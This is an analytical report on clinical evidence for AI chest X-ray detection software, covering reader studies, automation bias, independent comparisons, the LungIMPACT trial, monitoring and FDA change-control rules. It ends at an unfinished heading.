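The simplest explanation is that non-radiologists had more room to improve. Radiologists would have found many of the boxed abnormalities anyway, so those boxes added little. ChestView US had an AUC of 0.930 for nodules when Gleamer tested it alone. A reader well below that level could improve just by following the boxes, while a reader near it would have to combine the software's output with her own judgment to improve.

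The difference between the specialties was smallest for consolidation, where emergency physicians gained 1.7 times as much as radiologists, compared with 3.7 times for the pleural space. Emergency physicians see pneumonia routinely, so they may already be fairly good at recognizing it, but this is only a guess without the starting AUCs.

Even if emergency physicians gain more from the software than radiologists do, they may not read as well with it as radiologists do without it. An improvement from 0.70 to 0.836 (invented figures) would be impressive, but the physician would still be behind a radiologist at 0.90.

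Experienced emergency physicians still seem to need help. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists, not just trainees, improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. The same article cites a Taiwanese reader study in which the most junior readers' AUC improved most.

### The 2023 study of an earlier ChestView

*Using AI to Improve Radiologist Performance in Detection of Abnormalities* (Bennani, Regnard and colleagues, *Radiology*, December 2023) is a study of ChestView version 1.2.0. It included 500 patients at Cochin Hospital in Paris who had had a chest X-ray and a chest CT scan within 72 hours of each other. A senior thoracic radiologist marked abnormalities on the X-rays using the CT results, a stronger reference standard than a panel's opinion of the X-rays alone.

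The 12 readers were four thoracic radiologists, four general radiologists and four radiology residents. Each read half the X-rays with the software and half without, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves x-ray reads for rads with varying experience*. They may later have swapped halves, because Diagnostic Imaging reports that two of the 12 found a mass beside the spine without the software and all 12 found it with the software. Those results are possible only if all 12 read that X-ray both ways.

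Sensitivity rose for every group. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study* gives the gains for three findings, here in percentage points:

| Finding | All readers | Thoracic radiologists | General radiologists | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 26.2 | 5.7 | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Consolidation | 14.1 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 21.1 |
| Pleural effusion | 8.5 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 5.0 |

Average sensitivity also rose by 12 points for nodules and 5.9 for masses in the mediastinum or hila.

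Residents, the least experienced readers, gained less from the software than any other group on effusion and less than general radiologists on pneumothorax.

Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so a gain of 38.6 points means the general radiologists missed at least 38.6% of the pneumothoraces when they read without the software. Many of these were presumably small pockets of air that only the CT scan made obvious. The readers also didn't know why each patient had needed an X-ray. A radiologist who knew that a patient had just had a lung biopsy would look for escaped air much more carefully.

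The higher sensitivity did not increase false alarms. Average specificity rose by 3.9 percentage points for effusion, 3.7 for masses in the mediastinum or hila and 2.9 for consolidation, but did not rise for pneumothorax. Average reading time fell from 81 to 56 seconds, which would save about seven hours per 1,000 X-rays. Readers saved more time on normal images than on abnormal ones.

Six of the paper's 16 authors, including Bennani, list Gleamer as an affiliation. The disclosures for an earlier conference poster by Bennani and colleagues name Regnard as a founder of the company and three others as consultants. These ties are a good reason to want the study repeated by people without a stake in the product, though they don't make the results wrong.

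The results are also old. The article *Opinion paper*, which argues for ChestView, describes it as a convolutional neural network built on Detectron2, an open-source framework for finding objects in images. The September 2026 version may work quite differently. The 2023 figures are second-best evidence even for ChestView US, but they are easier to quote than AUC gains, and Diagnostic Imaging used them in its report on the 2025 clearance.

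### The reader study of qXR-Detect

Qure.ai published more about its readers than Gleamer did. According to the FDA summary, eighteen radiologists, emergency physicians and family doctors read 301 cases. In the first session, each reader alternated between blocks of cases with the software and blocks without it. At least 28 days later, they read the cases again with the conditions swapped. Practice should therefore improve readings with and without the software about equally.

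The main measure was the localization score from the previous section (wAFROC).

| Category | Without software | With software | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.727 | 0.791 | 0.06 |
| Pleura | 0.783 | 0.846 | 0.06 |
| Mediastinum, hila and heart | 0.686 | 0.777 | 0.09 |
| Bone | 0.712 | 0.813 | 0.10 |
| Hardware | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.01 |
| Other | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.04 |
| Overall | 0.689 | 0.751 | 0.06 |

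Seventeen of the 18 readers improved with the software. The readers barely improved on hardware, the category in which the software alone had its lowest localization score, probably because software that often misplaces or omits its marks is little help to a reader.

With the software, readers' sensitivity rose from 89.0% to 93.4% and their specificity from 55.6% to 62.2%. Their false marks fell from 42 to 33 per 100 images, so on average the software's false boxes did not lead these readers to report more abnormalities that weren't there.

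Without the software, readers had a specificity of 55.6%, meaning they found something suspicious on 44% of the X-rays that had no abnormality. A hospital could hardly function with that many false alarms. The readers had to look for anything suspicious in six broad categories, and they probably expected to find it. Much of the benefit may have come from the software reducing false alarms that readers would rarely raise at work.

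### Would the gains hold in practice?

Reader studies usually contain far more disease than clinicians see on a normal working day. About half the patients in the 2023 study had an abnormal X-ray, and the average was 2.2 abnormalities per patient. The high rate of disease changes how clinicians read, because they look harder for tumors when they have just seen several.

The benefit per patient also shrinks when disease is rare. If the 12-point gain for nodules held in a hospital where 50 of every 1,000 X-rays show a nodule, radiologists would find six more per 1,000 X-rays. If only 10 of every 1,000 X-rays showed a nodule, they would find about one more. ChestView US at its lower threshold would still draw false nodule boxes on about 44 of those 1,000 X-rays.

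*Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* describes a test with a more natural mix of cases. The researchers randomly sampled 230 X-rays from 6,006 consecutive outpatients, and 12 radiologists and lung specialists read them with and without a commercial product. Their average AUC rose from 0.861 to 0.886 with the software. This gain of 0.025 is smaller than any of the radiologists' gains with ChestView US. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from enrichment, because the software and readers also differed, and readers using qXR-Detect had the same overall gain in AUC on enriched cases.

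In an experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists read X-rays from Stanford with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, measured against a reference standard set by five experienced chest radiologists.

Clinical history brought the radiologists' answers 4% closer to the standard. The AI's predictions did not significantly improve the answers on average, even though the radiologists shifted their answers toward them. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made the answers worse when the AI was uncertain. They also slowed the radiologists by 4%, whereas the readers in the 2023 study became 31% faster.

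To explain how useful information could fail to help, Agarwal and colleagues modeled the way radiologists change their minds. In simplified form,

log(new odds) = b · (evidence from the AI) + d · log(old odds)

The odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. An ideal reader has b = 1 and d = 1, and counts only the information the AI adds to her own reading. In the model that fitted best, d was close to 1 but b was below 1, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they had read.

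Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of consolidation, or odds of 1 to 9 (all the numbers here are invented). A radiologist notices a vague shadow that triples the odds to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The AI raises its score because of the same shadow, so the score adds no new information and her estimate should stay at 25%. If she treats the score as independent evidence, she triples the odds again, to 50%. If she gives it half weight (b = 0.5), she still ends up at about 37%.

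This result does not transfer directly to ChestView US. The radiologists in the experiment saw probabilities for a list of findings, without boxes, and the main analysis covered only two broad findings. A box can point to something the reader has not noticed, which adds new information that a second opinion about a known shadow does not. But the dotted boxes in ChestView US express the kind of uncertainty that did harm in the experiment, so they should be tested separately.

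Readers in a study also know that no patient will suffer from their mistakes, but Agarwal and colleagues found some evidence that this doesn't make them less accurate. They offered a randomly chosen subset of radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference to the results, though a bonus is a weak substitute for the fear of missing a patient's cancer. Their participants were also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had first read the same X-rays during the patients' care.

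### Who benefits?

Software that helps readers on average can still make some of them worse. A later analysis of 140 radiologists from the same experiment, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, measured each reader's error separately on a scale from 0 to 100. With the AI's help, average error fell by 1.4 points for the radiologist who benefited most and rose by 1.3 points for the one who fared worst.

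Years in practice, specialization in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and accuracy without the AI all failed to predict which radiologists would benefit from it.

That last result seems to contradict the idea that weaker readers gain more, but part of the conflict comes from regression to the mean. A radiologist who has a bad day without the AI will probably do better the next time, with or without help. If researchers use the same cases to measure both her starting skill and her improvement, she looks like a weak reader who benefited from the AI. When the analysts measured the two on separate cases, the relationship between them was no longer significant.

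The ChestView US comparison avoids this problem because Gleamer grouped readers by specialty, not by their test scores. Training also differs much more between emergency physicians and radiologists than it does among radiologists. It is therefore reasonable to expect larger gains among emergency physicians as a group, but not to assume that a particular radiologist will benefit because she is new or has been making mistakes.

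Whether the AI helped depended on how accurate its prediction was. The radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the prediction was within 20 points of the correct probability, but grew by almost 17 points when the prediction was off by more than 80. Such large mistakes were very rare, but the increase in error shows that radiologists don't reliably recognize a bad prediction.

### Accepting wrong boxes

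Boxes drawn around suspicious areas seem to persuade clinicians more than some other ways of explaining an AI's advice. Paul Yi, a radiologist, helped run an experiment in which 220 US physicians each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was correct for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box with the advice, and others saw a typical example of the suspected disease.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with example images |
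|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly led to better diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, most physicians were too, and the type of explanation then made no significant difference. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of the errors the physicians would have made anyway. Yi concluded that radiologists must stay aware of the danger of relying too much on the computer, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

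More recent work has tested readers on other kinds of scan. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

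Experience protected readers less in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarized in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was advice from a new AI product. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were all correct. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

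These figures are probably higher than a hospital would see, because the experimenters set out to deceive the readers. But clinicians using a good product could develop on their own the trust that Dratsch and colleagues created on purpose. RSNA quotes Chang Min Park of Seoul National University, who found in a study of chest X-rays that a highly accurate AI sways readers more easily. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but clinicians might catch a smaller share of them.

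In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, however, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague, and their odds of reaching the correct final decision were about twice as high. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, 80.8% against 85.0%, because at the chosen threshold it raised more false alarms than a human first reader. These second readers were judging a complete opinion, which they may criticize more readily than a box that appears while they are still deciding.

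Emergency physicians may therefore have the most to gain and the most to lose from ChestView US. In the hospital with 10 nodules per 1,000 X-rays, accepting just one in ten of the 44 false nodule boxes would send about four patients for unnecessary CT scans. If the physicians' sensitivity rose by the same 12 points as in the 2023 study, they would find about one more nodule. That could still be worthwhile if the nodule is an early cancer, but the benefit is much less clear than the AUC gains suggest.

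A gain in AUC doesn't show whether readers re-examined the image or deferred to the software. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, another mammography study, residents sometimes changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, and the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. In a study like Gleamer's, which calculates the AUC from confidence scores, such a change counts as an improvement whenever the software is right. Results for the cases with wrong or missing boxes would show how often readers noticed the software's errors, but the FDA summaries for ChestView US and qXR-Detect do not include those results.

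## Independent comparisons and evidence from hospital use

Each manufacturer chose its own X-rays for its FDA tests, so nobody can rank the products by those results. Hospital researchers have begun to compare products by running several on the same images, and a few have studied the software in everyday use.

### Seven products on the same X-rays

In May 2026, Ahmed Maiter and colleagues at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals in England published a comparison of seven commercial products in *Radiology*. One was Gleamer's ChestView, version 1.5.X, according to *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026). The others came from Harrison.ai, InferVision, Milvue, Oxipit, Qure.ai and Rayscape.

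*Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection* used consecutive chest X-rays of 5,235 adults whose family doctors had referred them for any reason. It counted a case as positive if hospital records confirmed lung cancer and the tumor was visible on the X-ray in hindsight. Only 72 patients (1.4%) met both conditions. This mix of patients is much closer to ordinary practice than the mix in the 2023 reader study of ChestView.

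The published percentages translate into these numbers of patients:

| Reader | Cancers found, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 5,163 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' original reports | 43 | About 72 |
| The seven products | 15 to 56 | About 83 to 2,122 |

Three products found more of the cancers than the radiologists had, and four found fewer. All seven raised more false alarms.

Different thresholds explain some of this spread, but some products were better than others. The lowest overall accuracy, 58.7%, corresponds to about 3,073 correct answers. At the lowest specificity, about 3,041 of those were for patients without cancer, so the product with more than 2,000 false alarms found only about 32 cancers, fewer than the radiologists did. The highest negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who had no visible cancer) was 99.7%, which is possible only if some product found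 at least 55 of the cancers with no more than about 600 false alarms.

Labels account for some of the errors too. The products name their findings differently, so the researchers had to decide which outputs counted as a tumor. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reproduces an 86-year-old woman's X-ray with a shadow highly suggestive of cancer. Three products marked nothing, and another outlined the right area but labeled it as a collapsed segment of lung. A radiologist seeing that outline might well have suspected cancer. In another patient, a product labeled two nodules as infection, which could lead a clinician to prescribe antibiotics and wait.

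The products also agreed poorly with each other, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A hospital that switched products could therefore investigate a rather different group of patients.

If every additional false alarm led to a CT scan, the extra cost for these 5,235 patients would range from £1,200 to £244,000, depending on the product. This is a worst case, since a radiologist would dismiss many of the marks. But Maiter and colleagues warn that even experienced radiologists may hesitate to overrule the software, partly because they could be blamed if the software was right.

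RT Medical, a website that summarized the study, reports that the researchers anonymized the results of the seven products, so ChestView's results are unknown. Hall repeats the study's statement that only Qure.ai's qXR had FDA clearance, although the agency had cleared ChestView US in February 2025.

The Sheffield radiologists also set a high standard, because seven specialists in chest imaging had written 91% of the reports. A hospital without such specialists might gain more from the same software. All the X-rays came from one hospital and one X-ray system, so the products could rank differently elsewhere.

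### Small findings and crowded images

An earlier comparison shows how much the choice of patients matters. In *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested four products on X-rays of 2,040 consecutive patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists, and a third when they disagreed, decided the correct answers with access to each patient's earlier and later images. About a third of the patients had at least one of three findings, including airspace disease, which is similar to consolidation.

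The ranges in the table run from the lowest-scoring product to the highest:

| Finding | Sensitivity | Specificity with no finding or one | Specificity with four or more findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 72–91% | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Pneumothorax | 63–90% | 99–100% | 96–99% |
| Pleural effusion | 62–95% | 95–100% | 65–92% |

On X-rays with four or more findings, the products wrongly flagged airspace disease in 31–73% of patients without it. Patients in intensive care often have several abnormalities, as well as tubes and wires across the chest. A product that seems precise on a family doctor's patients could raise many false alarms in intensive care.

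Detection also varied with the size of the finding. The products found between 9% and 94% of small pneumothoraces and effusions, and at least 81% of larger ones. The study dates from 2023 and its X-rays from January 2020, so newer products may do better. A buyer can still ask for results by size and number of findings.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* describes another comparison, which tested seven nodule detectors on 386 Dutch X-rays but did not include ChestView.

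### Four products in the hands of radiologists

Maiter's and Plesner's groups tested the software on its own, but in a 2026 study, researchers at the Technical University of Munich had radiologists use it. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once without software and once with each of four commercial products. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, which describes the study, does not name the products.

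None of the products consistently improved accuracy. For effusions and nodules, several pairings of radiologist and product became less accurate because false alarms increased. Three of the five radiologists read faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is worrying because a confident radiologist is less likely to ask a colleague for a second look. In some pairings, the radiologist did ask for senior advice less often. Only one pairing led to fewer recommendations for CT scans.

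These results seem to contradict the 2023 reader study of ChestView, in which sensitivity rose for every group of readers. Much of the difference could come from the reference standards. Every patient in the 2023 study had a CT scan, so a reader got credit for reporting a faint nodule that only the scan confirmed. The Munich researchers used the original clinical reports, plus CT results where they existed. If the software marked a real nodule that the original radiologist had missed, and the patient never had a CT scan, a reader who accepted the mark was scored as wrong.

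The 2023 study also had far more abnormal X-rays, which give software more chances to help and fewer to raise false alarms. Both studies' results could therefore be accurate for their own patients. The Munich patients were more typical of routine practice, but the reference standard in that study was weaker.

### ChestView in Bern and Paris

ChestView has run in routine care at Bern University Hospital in Switzerland, alongside AZmed's Rayvolve. In *Novel Artificial Intelligence Chest X-ray Diagnostics*, Bosbach, Schoeni and colleagues compared both products' results with the radiologists' finished reports for 279 chest X-rays taken from March 10, 2024 onward. The software ran in the background and put its results in the hospital's image archive, where radiologists could open them if they wanted.

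| Finding | In the reports | Of those, marked by ChestView | Marked by ChestView only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 97 | 61 | 31 |
| Pleural effusion | 111 | 81 | 6 |
| Pneumothorax | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Nodule | 7 | 5 | 25 |
| Mediastinal mass | 8 | 4 | 24 |

The researchers also counted ChestView's uncertain marks, so the closest comparison is with the lower threshold in Gleamer's FDA test of ChestView US. The software found 85.3% of consolidations in that test, whereas it marked 63% of the consolidations in the Bern reports.

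That doesn't prove the software did worse in Bern. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever and has seen last week's X-ray may report a consolidation that the image alone barely shows. The Bern patients may also have been harder to image, as 63 of them were lying down. Among patients whose reports didn't mention consolidation, ChestView marked it in 12 of the 32 who were lying down, compared with 19 of the 143 who were standing. It also marked a smaller share of the reported effusions in patients lying down (22 of 35) than in those standing (53 of 69).

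The nodule results are the hardest to interpret. ChestView marked nodules in 30 patients, but the reports mentioned a nodule in only 5 of them. For the other 25, the radiologists may have rightly dismissed the marks, considered an old scar not worth mentioning, or never opened the results. Without CT scans, nobody can tell how many of those 25 patients had nodules.

Rayvolve seemed to have a lower threshold for marking fluid. It marked 94 of the 111 reported effusions, 13 more than ChestView, but it also marked 23 that weren't in the reports, compared with ChestView's 6. A radiologist who worries more about missing fluid than about false alarms would prefer Rayvolve to ChestView.

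Bosbach and colleagues used radiologists' reports as the standard, so their data can't establish their conclusion that both products performed comparably to radiologists on common findings. They caution elsewhere in the paper against mistaking agreement for accuracy. Agreement would also have risen if any radiologist changed a report to match the software's marks.

A study at Saint-Louis Hospital in Paris comes closer to measuring whether ChestView helps. Three emergency physicians and two radiologists read X-rays of 404 emergency patients, about three quarters of whom had none of the findings ChestView covers, according to Gleamer's summary. In their review of earlier work, Bosbach and colleagues note that sensitivity rose for consolidation, effusion and nodules.

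The Paris result is more favorable than the Munich result, which came from a similarly natural mix of patients. Most of the Paris readers were emergency physicians, who had more to gain from the software than radiologists did in Gleamer's FDA study. But all five readers read the X-rays first without the software and then, at least two weeks later, with it, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

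### Why heavy use is not evidence of benefit

DeepHealth says the European version of its software processes 2.8 million examinations a year, but this figure measures only how often the software runs. To measure benefit, researchers need to know how similar patients would have fared without the software.

Heavy use also increases the number of mistakes. If a product had the 4.4% false-alarm rate for nodules that Gleamer reported for ChestView US at the lower threshold, it would draw false nodule boxes on roughly 120,000 of 2.8 million X-rays. Radiologists might dismiss nearly all of them in seconds, or might order thousands of unnecessary CT scans.

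Comparing patients before and after a hospital installs the software is one way to estimate its benefit. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues review two British examples in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026). In a Scottish evaluation with 68 lung cancers, the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51. In an English hospital group, the time from X-ray to CT scan fell from 6 days to 3.6.

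Both services made many other changes at the same time. The Scottish service added a radiologist, administrative support and a "pathway navigator", and its costs rose by £3.59 per X-ray. The extra staff might have saved the same seven days without the software.

Other researchers measure the software's accuracy in routine work. AuntMinnie's *AI performs well triaging lung x-rays in real-world settings* describes a hospital that built triage software into its image archive and checked it on 20,944 emergency X-rays in 2023. The software's sensitivity was 89%, but sorting X-rays correctly does not necessarily get patients treated sooner.

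### The LungIMPACT trial

The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from LungIMPACT, a randomized trial that Woznitza and colleagues published in March 2026. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays taken at five National Health Service (NHS) hospital groups in England at the request of family doctors. Qure.ai's qXR, version 4.0, analyzed all the X-rays.

The researchers randomized days, not patients. On some days, the software alerted staff to X-rays it had flagged as abnormal, so that staff could report those first. On the other days, staff reported X-rays in the usual order. Radiologists could see the software's marks on the images every day, so the trial tested the effect of reading suspicious X-rays sooner, not whether the software improved detection.

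| Median time from the X-ray | With prioritization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To an urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis, the trial's closest measure of a health benefit, did not differ significantly.

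The likely reason is that reporting was only a small part of the wait. Prioritization saved about 13 hours, while a typical patient with cancer waited more than six weeks for a diagnosis. Other steps, such as getting a CT scan and seeing a specialist, take up most of that time. English guidance recommends a CT scan on the same day as a suspicious X-ray, but only 172 patients in the trial had a same-day scan, 88 with prioritization and 84 without.

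The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit. The typical time to diagnosis was 2% shorter with prioritization (95% interval, 17% shorter to 16% longer), so a saving of up to about eight days is still possible, as is a delay of about the same length.

An earlier trial shows that faster X-ray reading can matter when the hospital acts on the result at once. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, tested immediate reports by radiographers, who take X-rays and in some cases are also trained to report them. Patients with suspicious X-rays could have a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, without any AI. Only 49 patients had lung cancer, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the contrast with LungIMPACT probably comes from the workflow, because a report that arrives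 13 hours sooner is still too late for an immediate CT scan if the patient has already gone home.

In LungIMPACT, prioritization may also have led more patients to have an early CT scan. On days with prioritization, 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) had one within 14 days, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) on other days. A gap that large would be unlikely by chance if patients were independent, but patients X-rayed on the same day share staff and scanners. The number of scans was also not part of the trial's main analysis, which compared waiting times. The extra scans did not lead to more cancer diagnoses (269 with prioritization and 289 without).

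In 2024, AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* presented the trial's interim results much more optimistically. Hospitals that bought prioritization software because of that headline would have been disappointed by the final waiting times.

### What LungIMPACT suggests about detection

Radiologists had the marks on every day of the trial, so any benefit or harm from them would affect both groups equally and cancel out. Woznitza and colleagues nevertheless think that comparing AI with no AI would probably not show a meaningful difference in the time to a CT scan. That seems too strong, because detection software helps mainly by changing which patients get a scan, and a patient whose tumor goes unnoticed may not get one for months.

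An unplanned analysis of the 558 patients with lung cancer gives some idea of how many could benefit:

| Radiologist's or radiographer's report | Software's result | Patients with cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

In 53 patients, nearly one in ten, the software marked something on an X-ray that a human had reported as normal. These patients waited about ten weeks longer for a diagnosis than patients whose X-rays were abnormal according to both the software and the human. Clinicians might have found some of these cancers earlier if they had acted on all of those marks.

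The number who could have benefited is probably lower. The software may have marked something unrelated to the cancer, such as an enlarged heart, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the human reader had definitely made a mistake. The readers could also see the marks, so displaying them had not been enough.

Acting on every mark would also have produced many false alarms. The software's results differed from the report on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Expert reviewers examined these cases and judged 5,783 nodule marks false, more than 100 for each of the 53 patients. They also rejected 11,284 marks for opacity, a broad term for a whitish area in the lung. Readers told the researchers they could dismiss most false marks quickly.

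The experts recommended some action in 4,994 of the 26,505 cases they reviewed. The paper's abstract gives 6,750, a total that wrongly includes 1,756 cases nobody reviewed. Most recommendations were for follow-up by a family doctor, not for suspected cancer.

These results are a useful check on studies that test software only on missed cancers. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports on one such study of a Qure.ai product, presented at a conference in April, and quotes the company's chief medical officer predicting that AI "will substantially reduce missed diagnoses". Such studies can measure how many missed cancers the software marks, but not how many healthy patients it would also mark or whether a busy radiologist would believe it.

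### Trials of detection software

According to AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening*, a randomized trial by Ju Gang Nam of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues showed that commercial software helps find nodules that need follow-up in people having health checks. This is stronger evidence than a reader study because the radiologists were making decisions about real patients.

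The trial measured how many nodules were found but did not measure whether finding them saved lives, and some nodules that need follow-up turn out to be harmless. The FDA did not clear ChestView US for screening people like those in the trial.

Two further trials may help. According to Woznitza and colleagues, one in Glasgow is testing prioritization again, with the time to a CT scan in patients with lung cancer as its main measure. The other, LuAna, tests chest X-ray AI where doctors and equipment are scarce. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) sets out its protocol, which uses a "stepped-wedge" design in which sites start using the software at different times, in random order. Each site can serve as its own comparison, and comparison with sites still waiting can show which changes would have happened anyway. This design could have separated the software's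 effect from that of the new staff in the Scottish evaluation, provided the staff didn't arrive at the same time as the software.

In January 2026, *The Lancet* published Gommers and colleagues' trial of AI-supported mammography in about 106,000 Swedish women. The trial shows that randomized tests of image-reading AI are feasible at this scale.

### Monitoring after installation

A trial tests a product as it exists at the time. Qure.ai did not update qXR during LungIMPACT, which kept the results consistent, but the Sheffield researchers were already testing the next version, 4.1. ChestView went from version 1.2.0 in the 2023 reader study to 1.5.X in Sheffield. Hospitals also change, such as when they buy a new X-ray machine or start treating sicker patients. None of these studies tracked a product's accuracy for years after installation, so they can't show how much accuracy changes over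 time.

A hospital can monitor its detection software by comparing the software's marks with the finished reports and asking an expert to review the disagreements, as the LungIMPACT researchers did. This method misses errors that the human reader and the software both make. In 33 of the trial's patients with cancer, both had classified the X-ray as normal, and the researchers could identify these patients only because they had linked the X-rays to later diagnoses.

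Monitoring how well software detects rare findings takes a long time. ChestView's measured sensitivity of 71% in Bern was based on seven reported nodules, so its 95% interval is 36% to 92%. A hospital would need about 250 patients with nodules to measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within five percentage points. If 1 in 100 X-rays showed a nodule, that would take about 25,000 X-rays, and the manufacturer might release another version before the hospital had collected them.

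Counting the software's boxes can reveal some problems much sooner. If the share of X-rays with a nodule box doubled in the week after a new machine arrived, the hospital would have good reason to investigate, even before anyone knew which boxes were wrong. A steady count doesn't rule out a problem, because the software could be missing more nodules while marking more harmless scars.

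## What later changes and report drafting would need from the FDA

DeepHealth expects its foundation model to speed up work on further findings and workflow functions. Sham Sokka, the company's chief operating and technology officer, also speaks of future "intelligent interactive experiences", according to Imaging Technology News. The FDA clears a named device for stated uses, so the clearance of Chest XRay doesn't cover everything the model inside it could do. Even if the encoder already captures a broken rib well enough for a small classifier to recognize it, DeepHealth can't sell that function in the United States until the FDA has cleared a device that includes it.

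How much FDA review a new function needs depends on the change. Three hypothetical changes to Chest XRay show the range. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) specifies changes that the FDA authorizes in advance.

| Change | Without a PCCP | With a PCCP |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for the same four findings | Probably a new 510(k) | No new submission, if the plan covers the change |
| Marking rib fractures as well | A new 510(k) | Probably still a new 510(k) |
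| Drafting the radiologist's report | A new 510(k), or another route if no predicate fits | Almost certainly a new submission |

### Retraining for the same four findings

If DeepHealth retrained Chest XRay on another million X-rays and changed nothing else, it would have to make the first assessment of whether the change needed a new 510(k). Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a manufacturer needs one for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in the device's intended use. Manufacturers can use FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) to make this assessment.

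Improvements can also require a new 510(k). The FDA would expect one if DeepHealth retrained the software to find significantly more nodules. If the company aimed for a smaller improvement, it would still have to check for unintended effects, such as more boxes that falsely mark consolidation. It could not sell a version that needs a new 510(k) until the FDA had cleared it.

Many software changes don't need a new 510(k). Security fixes that affect nothing else usually don't, nor do changes that only return the software to its cleared specifications, according to a summary of a 2016 draft of the guidance by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. A change that affects how the device works clinically probably does need one. Retraining almost always changes which X-rays get boxes, so it will usually be hard to treat as minor. The same is true of lowering a threshold, even if the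 model stays the same.

For changes that need no submission, the manufacturer tests and documents the new version under the FDA's quality rules. Inspectors can ask to see the records, but hospitals and patients normally can't.

### What a change control plan contains

A manufacturer submits a PCCP with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) states that the plan should describe the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. An earlier edition of the guidance (2024) gives the formal names of these three parts. The examples in the last column are invented.

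| Part | Contents | Example for retraining Chest XRay |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain on new X-rays of adults, with the same findings and display |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release updates | Compare old and new versions on unseen images; reject the update if sensitivity for any finding may have fallen by more than one percentage point |
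| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to limit the risks | Better nodule detection could come with more missed pneumothoraces, so test air and fluid separately |

Suppose both versions analyze 800 X-rays with nodules. The new version finds 24 nodules that the old one missed, but misses 16 that the old one found. Sensitivity therefore rises by 8 in 800, or one percentage point. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about 2.5 points, so the update passes the hypothetical test for nodules. The 16 newly missed nodules would still be worth examining, particularly if most came from one type of X-ray machine.

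The protocol also has to keep chance results from being counted as improvements. If DeepHealth tried 20 retrained versions on the same 800 images and released the one with the highest score, part of the apparent improvement would be due to chance. Testing the chosen version on new images would avoid this.

Several products may share a foundation model's encoder, so updating it could change the output of all of them. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for one product would not cover the others. In a webinar, the FDA described an authorized PCCP as a technological characteristic of the device it was authorized with.

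### Which chest X-ray products have a plan?

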